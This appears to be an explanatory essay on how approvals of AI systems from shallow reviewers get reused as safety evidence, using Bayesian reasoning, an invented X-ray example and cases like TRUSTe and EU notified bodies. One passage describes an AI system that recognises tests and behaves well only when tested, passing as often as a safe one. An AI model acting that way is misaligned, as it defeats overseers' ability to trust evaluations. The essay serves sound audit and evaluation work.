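# When approvals from weak reviewers are reused as evidence of AI safety elsewhere

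## Reviews, approvals and the ways they are reused

Hospitals, employers and governments that buy AI systems rarely test them from scratch and instead rely on examinations by others. A laboratory tests a program, an auditor reviews a company's safety procedures, or a regulator reads a file, and if the result is good enough, someone issues a document saying so. An authority in another country may then accept that document, or a sales team may attach it to a bid. Much of this reuse is sensible because it avoids running the same tests twice. It becomes a problem when the first examination was shallow and the people relying on it can't tell.

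A review here means any test, audit, inspection, document check or other examination of an AI system or its developer that can end in a pass. An approval is the resulting statement, such as a certificate, licence, audit opinion or published test result. A relying party is anyone who accepts that statement as evidence without repeating the review.

### One approval, followed through four steps

In an invented example, a company sells a program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves any that seem to show one to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company hires a laboratory, which spends ten working days testing version 3.1 on 3,000 X-rays of adults from two hospitals. Of these, 240 show a collapsed lung, and the program catches 228 of them, or 95%. It catches 216 of the 220 taken on fixed machines, but only 12 of the 20 taken on the portable machines that staff wheel to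 a patient's bed.

The laboratory records all this. It also notes that it tested no children, so some knowledge is already missing at this first step. It adds that it assumed a radiologist would read every image within the hour, and that it could reach the program only over the internet. The laboratory never saw the training images, so it cannot rule out that they included some of its 3,000 X-rays, which would inflate the program's score.

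The approval that follows is a one-page certificate. It lists the product's name, the version number, the date, the standard (which requires a catch rate of at least 90%) and the word "pass". The breakdown between fixed and portable machines and the paragraph about access appear only in the full report, which the company keeps confidential.

Eight months later the company bids for a contract with a hospital group abroad. It is now selling version 3.4, which contains a retrained model. The bid describes the product as "independently certified, 95% accurate", without saying which version was certified or what the 95% refers to. The laboratory measured the share of collapsed lungs that the program caught, and a program can do well on that measure while raising many false alarms.

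Finally, the purchasing officer, who is the relying party, gives the bid full marks for independent certification on a scoring sheet. The group buys the program and uses it on night shifts, when most images come from portable machines and no radiologist looks at the queue until morning. Nobody has said anything false, apart from the loose word "accurate", but the evidence for this use consists of 12 catches out of 20 by an older version, under an assumption about radiologists that does not hold on those shifts.

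*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would limit a finding much more closely to what was reviewed. It recommends that the record of each review list the version and its components, the permitted and excluded uses, who operates the system, who makes the final decision, and what the reviewer left out. It also says that a finding should not carry over automatically to another workplace, jurisdiction or group of users, and that a new version should be reviewed again. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has developers disclose whether their results came from a version other than the released one, and which caveats apply when someone quotes the results in outside claims. Either practice would have given the purchasing officer details to ask about.

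A rule that every update voids the finding would, if applied strictly, make most approvals worthless within weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that third-party review of every change would be excessive. But it is hard to tell which changes matter, and the buyer is usually in the worst position to judge.

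Approvals are also reused outside sales documents. One authority may recognise another's approval. A developer may point to an earlier system that a regulator cleared and argue that the new one is similar enough. A company may offer a certificate about its management as evidence about its products. Developers also quote audit opinions and test scores in advertising and release documents.

### Declarations, certificates and accreditation

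An approval's worth depends partly on who issued it. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies examinations by the examiner's relation to the thing being examined. A first-party examination is done by the organisation that provides the product, or by a consultant working on its behalf and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the product. This group includes buyers and regulators who act for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

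Self-attestation is a developer's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a named standard. It matters which of these the certificate covers, because a company can hold a valid certificate for how it manages information security while its X-ray program misses two in five collapsed lungs on portable machines.

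In accreditation, an authority examines a certifying body or laboratory to judge whether it is competent and impartial. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes accreditation as the last level of public control. It also links accreditation to mutual recognition, an agreement under which each side accepts the other's assessments without repeating them. A foreign authority that doesn't know the laboratory can at least check who accredited it. Under European law's presumption of conformity, a developer that follows certain official standards is treated as meeting the matching legal requirements until someone shows otherwise.

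Much of this oversight of reviewers is missing for AI. An international standard covers bodies that certify how a company manages its AI, but Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but it does not require any developer to use one.

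The ISO/IEC standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and treats impartiality as a separate quality, so a laboratory that the developer chose and paid can still be a third party. A statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not a legal or contractual guarantee. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces this point from the same standard.

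### What makes a review deep

The depth of a review is how likely it was to find a serious fault if there was one. It depends on the review's scope, the reviewer's access, time, skill and independence, and the standard the reviewer applied.

Two reviewers could both pass the X-ray program after very different reviews. One has two weeks and a folder containing the company's own test report, risk analysis and complaints procedure. The other has five months, in which she runs the program on images she collected herself, reads the training records, interviews the engineers and watches the program being used on a ward. The first reviewer can spot missing documents and contradictory figures. But if the company never split its results by type of machine, even a careful reading of the folder won't reveal the fault with portable machines. Kalkar and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Smith, McKenzie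 and Jones, describe evaluations limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The second reviewer would very probably find the fault, and might also find test images among the training data.

Brundage and colleagues draw a similar contrast for the most capable general-purpose models, as part of a formal scale of assurance levels. In the lighter review, a small team spends a few weeks querying the system and reading a limited set of internal papers. This goes further than a check of documents because the reviewers query the system themselves. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring failures in the safeguards. They tend to miss abilities that take skilled coaxing, gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do, and anything the company hides. The next level takes months and adds partial views of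 the model's internal workings, samples of training logs and interviews across several departments. Reviewers can then rerun some of the company's own tests, and so catch sloppy practice or cherry-picked results. They can still miss problems outside their sample, and sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that the lighter review costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the deeper one $1 million or more.

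*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a reviewer's access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. A reviewer who can test only the public product runs into its safety filters, which can hide what the underlying model can do. A clean result is then of little use if someone later finds a way round the filters. Time is often the most limited of the three. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Access has since begun to widen. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, though disputes over what the evaluators may publish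 began almost immediately.

The standard itself can also be inadequate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however well the laboratory tests the cord. The X-ray standard had the same defect. It set a minimum catch rate overall but not for each type of machine, so the program could pass with a 60% catch rate on the images that mattered most to the eventual buyer.

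Strength in one of these components does not make up for weakness in another. A team that lacks the skill to use its access will gain little from five months of it, and a brilliant team given only a folder of documents can review only those documents.

### Weak reviewers, fraud and overreading

A weak reviewer is one whose process would pass many unsafe systems. One bad pass is not enough to show weakness, since even a thorough reviewer will miss things. One shallow review is not enough either, since a client may order only a limited review from a strong laboratory.

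Even honest, hardworking reviewers can produce weak reviews that miss many problems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws together surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing that access or receiving legal threats. The pool of qualified people is small and, according to Kalkar and colleagues, overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies under review and the evaluators those companies hire.

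Fraud is different because it requires an intention to deceive. For example, a developer might conceal a failed test, or a reviewer might sign for a test that nobody ran. Brundage and colleagues take the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing. They expect reviews at the lighter end of their scale to catch some errors but to be much less likely to catch deliberate deception. A dishonest developer can therefore easily deceive an honest but weak reviewer.

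The X-ray story did not necessarily involve either of these. The laboratory found the fault with portable machines and recorded it. The error was reading a narrow result as a broad one, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". This can happen when a reviewer examines a company's flagship product and outsiders draw conclusions about everything else the company runs. It can also happen when the developer changes a filter or connects a new tool after the review, or when parts that are safe separately become unsafe in combination. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem, known as the "expectations gap", for decades. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while the auditor has promised much less. Better-funded laboratories would not have helped the hospital group, which needed to see the page with the 12 out of 20 on it.

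The worry that AI audits reassure more than they should goes back in large part to Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). Governments had begun to adopt or consider mandatory audits of algorithmic systems, hoping to hold agencies and firms accountable for the harm those systems do. Goodman and Trehu argued that audits would not achieve this while the word "audit" remained ambiguous and audit standards remained inadequate. Without clearer requirements and more independent auditors, auditing could turn into audit-washing, which, like greenwashing, mainly improves appearances. Reuse makes the problem worse, because anyone relying on an audit at second or third hand has even less chance of finding out what it covered.

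People who audit AI systems share this concern. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of auditing, but notes that an audit that finds only some of the flaws still reduces the danger. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is more critical. It argues that internal auditing easily becomes safety-washing, that external auditing is better but needs credible standards, and that current approaches can be actively harmful. This criticism is probably too strong when a buyer can read the whole audit report, but about right when the buyer sees only the certificate.

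## How much a pass should raise confidence

A buyer who sees only a certificate can still estimate how much it should reassure them if they can guess how often the reviewer fails safe and unsafe systems. Let *d* be the chance that a review fails an unsafe system, and *f* the chance that it fails a safe one, which is its false alarm rate. A deep review has a high *d*.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, so the risk before any review is 10%. If *f* is 0.05, 855 of the 900 safe systems pass. A shallow reviewer with *d* = 0.2 also passes 80 of the unsafe systems, so 80 of its 935 passes are unsafe, or about 8.6%. A deep reviewer with *d* = 0.9 passes only 10 unsafe systems, so the remaining risk is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. The two certificates may look identical, even though a pass from the deep reviewer lowers the risk by about 88%, compared with about 14% for the shallow one.

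The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds. The odds of safety are the chance that a system is safe divided by the chance that it is unsafe, which at the start is 900 to 100, or 9. Safe systems pass with probability 1 − *f* and unsafe ones with probability 1 − *d*, so:

odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the shallow review it is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises the odds from 9 to 10.7. For the deep review it is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, which raises them to 85.5. The risk left after a pass also depends on the starting risk. If 30% of systems were unsafe before review, a shallow pass would leave a risk of 26.5% and a deep pass 4.3%.

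A harsh reviewer is therefore not necessarily a deep one. A reviewer who rejects half of all applicants for untidy paperwork, safe and unsafe alike, has *d* = *f* = 0.5, and a pass from that reviewer is no evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, or attacking a model to provoke harmful output. In one of its examples, the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so withstanding it multiplies a model's odds of being safe by 9. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the multiplier is only 1.5. Testers usually advertise the success rate against unsafe models, which is 90% in both cases.

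A failed review multiplies the odds of safety by *f*/*d*. Even for the shallow reviewer, this ratio is 0.05/0.2, which raises the risk from 10% to about 31%. A failed review from a weak reviewer can therefore be quite informative, but developers reuse only the passes, which give almost no evidence of safety.

### When the buyer cannot see the depth

Now suppose the certificate doesn't reveal which kind of reviewer issued it, and that systems are randomly split in half between shallow and deep reviewers. Of the 100 unsafe systems, 40 pass shallow review and 5 pass deep review. With the 855 safe systems that pass, there are 900 passes, of which 5% are unsafe. Buyers who rely on that average trust the shallow certificates too much and the deep ones too little. They assign a 5% risk to a system that passed deep review, when the true figure is 1.2%, so its developer gets a poor return on the extra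 money paid for that review.

Random assignment is also a generous assumption. If 90 of the 100 unsafe systems go to shallow reviewers, 73 unsafe systems pass and the risk rises to 7.9%. If all 100 do, the risk returns to 8.6%, the same as if every reviewer were shallow. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company that skimps on safety engineering may well skimp on its reviewer too. Trying several reviewers and disclosing only the passes also raises the risk. If all the unsafe systems go to shallow reviewers and the safe ones are still split evenly, a buyer who learns that a certificate was shallow should put the risk at about 16%, higher than before any review, because the choice of reviewer is itself a bad sign.

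Outsiders often cannot tell how thoroughly the most capable AI models were evaluated. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators placed inside AI companies, warns that a brief public report would leave outsiders unable to judge the evidence behind its conclusions. It suggests that evaluators disclose any limits on their access and independence, and say whether redactions matter to their conclusions. It cites as a precedent an investigation of OpenAI by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who described its scope, methods, access limits and the significance of the redactions. Even in that case, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description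 of the engagement.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But reviewers can usually safely disclose how long they worked, what access they had and which level of assurance they aimed for. Those facts would be enough to distinguish the 8.6% from the 1.2%.

### Five approvals, or one approval five times

A product with five approvals may be safer than a product with one. If five shallow reviewers each examine the 1,000 systems independently, about 33 of the unsafe systems and 696 of the safe ones pass all five reviews, so about 4.5% of the systems that pass are unsafe. Independence here means that when one reviewer misses an unsafe system, the next reviewer is no more likely to miss it.

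A system would have to pass fourteen independent shallow reviews to justify more confidence than passing a single deep one would, and more than half of safe systems would fail at least one of the fourteen.

If one shallow reviewer examines the system and four other authorities just accept the result, the risk stays at 8.6%, because the same 80 unsafe systems that passed the first review receive all five approvals. A buyer who counts the approvals as five separate reviews will put the risk at 4.5%, understating it by almost half. An authority adds evidence only if it does something that could have stopped an unsafe system, such as reading the full report and refusing some applicants. It is then doing its own review, perhaps with a small *d*.

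Recognition can still work well if the original review was deep. Five authorities that share a deep review all face a risk of 1.2%, which is much lower than the risk from five shallow reviews of their own, and sharing also costs less.

Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between full independence and mere copying. They may use the same public test questions or follow the same standard, and they increasingly use similar AI models to do the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey sampling for this situation. If *n* reviewers have misses with an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the effective number of reviewers is:

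*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With five reviewers and *r* = 0.5, this gives 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more reviewers of the same kind never raises the result above 1/*r*, which here is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI judges are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. This is a reason not to assume that models from different vendors make independent errors, although judging sentence pairs is very different from reviewing a medical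 device.

The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average. The average miss rate of five such reviewers, for example, fluctuates as much as that of 1.7 independent ones. It is not the number of times a buyer should multiply the odds of safety by the likelihood ratio of a single pass. For two reviewers, the correlation determines the combined effect of their passes if their error rates are known. When two shallow reviewers with *r* = 0.5, for false alarms as well as misses, both pass a system, the remaining risk is about 8.0%, between the 7.3% after two independent passes and the 8.6% after one.

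The rate at which two reviewers miss the same fault does not determine how often every member of a larger panel will miss it. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this by comparing two models of how misses arise. In both, each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers miss the same fault 4.94% of the time. If the correlation comes from faults that every reviewer misses, all nine members of a panel miss 4.64% of faults. If it comes from faults that vary smoothly in difficulty, all nine miss only 0.94%, an almost fivefold difference. So a buyer should care less about the number of reviewers than about whether at least one of them works differently from the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander accordingly grade an audit by its weakest form of independence.

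The reviewed system can also cause reviewers to miss the same problems. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI system that is as likely as not to be malicious. If a malicious system misbehaved on 1% of inputs, independently each time, about a thousand clean tests would cut the odds of malice from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious system can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it does, it passes as often as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing another thousand tests, or review by another thousand reviewers using similar tests, would not change the odds.

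### How a valid pass loses value in transfer

So far the reviewer and the buyer have been asking about the same system in the same use, but this often changes when an approval is reused elsewhere. As Kaur explains, a test without a single harmful result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test inputs to the deployed ones. A fault can affect only inputs that are rare in the test but make up most of those in use, as with the X-ray program and its portable machines. For the buyer's purposes, *d* may then be as low as *f*, even though the reviewer did nothing wrong.

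A new software version is the clearest case. If a deep review left a risk of 1.2%, and the developer then ships an update with a 5% chance of introducing a serious new fault, the risk rises to about 6.1% and most of the benefit of the review is lost. When a service runs on the provider's computers, the buyer may not know that anything has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four language models judge pitches as venture investors in September 2025. The pitches differed only in the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini could repeat the audit in the same way on only one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because providers had retired two of the others and withdrawn the third from the service used to reach it.

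The surviving model received identical prompts under the same dated name, yet its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth and an advantage for French names had disappeared, though neither change was statistically significant on its own under the stricter test. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Every model and every successor favoured founders from elite universities, so the direction of the bias carried over, but its size and form did not. DeepSeek's older model had funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often, while the gap in the amounts given to those it funded shrank.

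New users can expose faults that the original test population did not. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 to the 375 versions in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A program translated the requests and another model scored the answers, so the exact count is unreliable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes with more human checking, tested two open models in ten languages. It found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones.

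Some models avoid this loss. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores both in English and across all four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four. So an English-language pass seems to transfer well for some of the strongest models and badly for some others, and a buyer can't tell from the pass alone which kind of model they have.

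How much a pass should raise confidence also depends on the setting, including the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of agent software. Two of the three changed the average score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some shifts for individual models were much larger. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this third kind of software lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the effect comes from measurement, because splitting the task often removed the multiple-choice options, and question format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. That doesn't make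 the score more useful to someone relying on it to choose a product, because the product probably won't be answering multiple-choice questions.

Threats can change while the product and its users stay the same. A review in January may show that a chatbot's filter blocks every known attack, but someone may publish a new one in June. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, notes that the assumptions behind a risk estimate can fail as attackers, defences and AI capabilities change. Participants generally thought that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough, and that events such as a novel attack campaign or a much more capable model should also prompt an update.

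Finally, the second place may apply a stricter standard. More systems then count as unsafe there, including some with faults the first reviewer was never asked to look for. The relying party may also need stronger evidence about the faults the reviewer did look for. Kaur derives the required strength from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe system as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should ask for a likelihood ratio of at least 100. The deep review above, with its likelihood ratio of 9.5, would not satisfy that regulator, though it might reasonably satisfy one who regarded the release as 5 times as bad.

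How much confidence in a system should carry over from one setting to another depends partly on how narrow the system's job is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a bounded workflow may allow a defensible description of future inputs, while open-ended conversation with a language model does not. For example, a hospital can list its X-ray machines and check whether the test sample represents them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, records which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change to one component needn't invalidate all the evidence.

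### Where the numbers come from

The model treats safety as a yes-or-no property and *d* as one number, but systems cause harm at different rates, and a review that is deep for common harms can be shallow for rare ones. Suppose a test of 520 independent prompts finds nothing harmful. By Kaur's formulas, this multiplies the odds of the safer answer by almost 14 if the question is whether a system causes harm on 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 if the question is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A 10% prior probability of the higher harm rate would fall to 0.8% in the first case and 7.9% in the second. Test prompts are also rarely independent. If the 520 came in families of 25 variations with a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated reviewers would count them as about 153 independent prompts.

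To measure *d*, someone has to give reviewers systems with known faults and count how many they catch. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this for an AI auditor. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and let GPT-6 Astra query all 32 without telling it which were flawed. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. The flaws were also large, and the instructions had described all three kinds.

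The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models as well. If any reported problem counted as a failed review, *f* would be about 0.88. With *d* at 0.96, the likelihood ratio of a pass would then be about 3, compared with about 24 at *f* = 0.05. Many of the reports described real but tiny irregularities in the models, so whether they were false alarms depends on how large a fault must be to make a system unsafe.

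Planted faults can test human reviewers too. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. This gives an estimate of *d* = 0.75, but so small a sample is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.99, and the same teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Planted faults can also test a whole certification scheme. In the investigation described in *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, invented 20 products and applied for the government's energy-efficiency label. Good Morning America reported that 15 received it, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air purifier" made of a space heater with a feather duster on top. The scheme therefore stopped at most a quarter of these products, even though they should have been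 easy to spot.

Such measurements are rare for AI reviews. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous ability and could use them to measure how often their tests detect it, but almost none report the result. A buyer without a figure for *d* can still calculate how high it would need to be. For a pass to lower the estimated risk from 10% to below 2%, with *f* at 0.05, the review must catch at least 83% of unsafe systems. To get below 1%, it must catch 91%. The buyer can then judge whether a two-week review of documents could plausibly have caught that many.

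## Why companies seek lenient reviewers, and what makes reviewers stricter

Companies that need an approval can usually choose who reviews them, and they usually pay for the review. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) finds the same arrangement in financial accounting, food safety and the carbon offset market. A reviewer may lose the next contract by failing a client, and may win several by being known as lenient. Lenient reviews also cost less to produce, because nobody needs to pay for measurements if both sides know the result in advance.

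As this account predicts, car owners tend not to return to emissions testing stations that failed their cars, according to research cited in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in many industries. Stations with more opportunities to sell the owner other services also passed more cars that exceeded emissions limits. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. However, one study found that the hope of selling other services did not lower the quality of expert reports for takeover targets.

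Companies that control an audit can also keep a bad result private and hire another reviewer. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue then required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report.

### Trying three reviewers and showing one pass

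Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of unsafe systems. A company that takes an unsafe system to one reviewer gets a pass 30% of the time. If it tries three reviewers whose misses are independent, all three catch the fault only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the time. The company therefore gets at least one pass about 66% of the time, even if no reviewer is corrupt or lowers its standards.

Assume again that 10% of systems are unsafe and that each reviewer fails 5% of the safe ones. If every company gets one review, a system that passes has a 3.4% chance of being unsafe. If every company can try up to three reviewers and show buyers only the pass, that chance doubles to 6.8%. A buyer who learned that a particular system had failed twice before it passed should put the chance at about 87%, because the two hidden failures are much stronger evidence than the pass.

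Independence between reviewers makes several disclosed passes more convincing, but here it helps the company. If all three reviewers missed exactly the same faults, the company would gain nothing from the second and third attempts, and the figure would stay at 30%.

A company may legitimately seek another review after failing one and fixing the fault, which is how reviews are supposed to improve products. But the final certificate looks the same if the company instead found a more lenient reviewer.

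In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this kind of selection to explain why credit ratings had become inflated before the financial crisis. Issuers of securities had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain a recent change. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, every rating agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, the issuer can see several ratings before choosing which to publish, and investors take the published rating at face value. Issuers gain nothing by shopping for ratings of simple assets, because the agencies agree, but the agencies' estimates of complex assets differ, and the highest is usually too high.

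If the agencies' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of three ratings is on average about 0.8 points above the truth. With a standard deviation of 5 points, this bias grows to 4.2 points with three agencies and 5.8 with five. More competition between honest reviewers therefore inflates the published ratings further. Evaluators of a general-purpose AI model can reasonably disagree about which tests to run and how to score them, so their results probably resemble ratings of the complex asset.

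In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) reach a more favourable view of the company's freedom to choose. In their model, the owner of a product picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the owner and how much they care about users. The certifier studies the product, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more people.

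In a simplified example, a product's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from a loss of $60 to a gain of $40, and neither the owner nor the user knows the value. The average is a loss of $10, so nobody buys the product without an endorsement. A certifier who rejects only products that would lose the user more than $40 passes 80% of them, and an endorsed product is worth $0 on average, just enough for users to accept it. The owner has no reason to choose a stricter certifier, even though half of the endorsed products leave their users worse off.

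If the range instead runs from a loss of $80 to a gain of $20, users need more persuading. The most lenient certifier they will believe rejects every product with a loss greater than $20, so only 40% of products pass. This matches a central result of the model, that owners of more attractive products can use friendlier certifiers and still persuade users. The longer working paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, adds that regulation cannot improve on the owner's choice when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation can do harm when the product is more attractive than that.

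These conclusions depend on users knowing how strict each certifier is. A hospital that sees only the word "pass" doesn't know this, so its position is closer to that of the investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. In Lerner and Tirole's model, users also bear the consequences of their own decisions, whereas a patient with a collapsed lung took no part in buying the software.

### Seals for untrustworthy websites

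In the early 2000s, websites could pay up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal from a certifier called TRUSTe. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the safety of sites with and without the seal, using data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a separate email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

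Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the seal should have multiplied a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45, so it was better treated as a mild warning.

One innocent explanation is that sites with seals tend to have more features that can fail an automated test. When Edelman limited the comparison to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

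Edelman attributes the result to TRUSTe's revenue and its light checks. TRUSTe earned a fee only if it certified the applicant. It relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and it had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change its practices. The membership seems to have worsened gradually. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable ones could exploit until users noticed.

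TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of four companies that Edelman had singled out, TRUSTe said that two had left the programme and that one had never held a seal and was on its customer list by mistake. It said the fourth, a maker of tracking software, was properly certified under the rules for websites but would have to submit its software to a new, separate programme.

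The objection about privacy has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send and did not cover downloaded software. Some of the sites Edelman counted as untrustworthy may therefore have met the standard. His comparison cannot show whether TRUSTe checked sites carelessly or had a standard that left out much of what users cared about. The distinction hardly mattered to users, who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

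BBBOnLine, a smaller and stricter competitor, did better. It required membership of a local business bureau and a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, too few for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. Its reviews were slow, applicants waited in a queue, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

### A hip implant that did not exist

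The certification of medical devices in Europe is a closer parallel to approvals that cross borders. National governments designate certifying organisations, called notified bodies, and a certificate from any of them allows a manufacturer to sell a device throughout the European market. Manufacturers can therefore look for the most lenient notified body.

In 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, sent undercover reporters to test how easily they could get approval for an invented hip implant, modelled on one that its maker had recalled on safety grounds in 2010. *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), by the journal's editor, recounts that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies and eventually submitted a full dossier to one. That body was happy with the design and said it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a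 factory visit.

Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. It adds that a representative of one body said they were on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and that the body's fee depended on whether the product passed. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two Turkish bodies offered to loosen requirements to speed up the process.

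According to Fierce Biotech, the Slovak certifier EVPU declined to comment, and its competitor ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, a third certifier, said its technical review would have found the problem and it would have denied approval. Hungary's regulator investigated the certifiers under its authority and concluded that they had known about the product's risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*.

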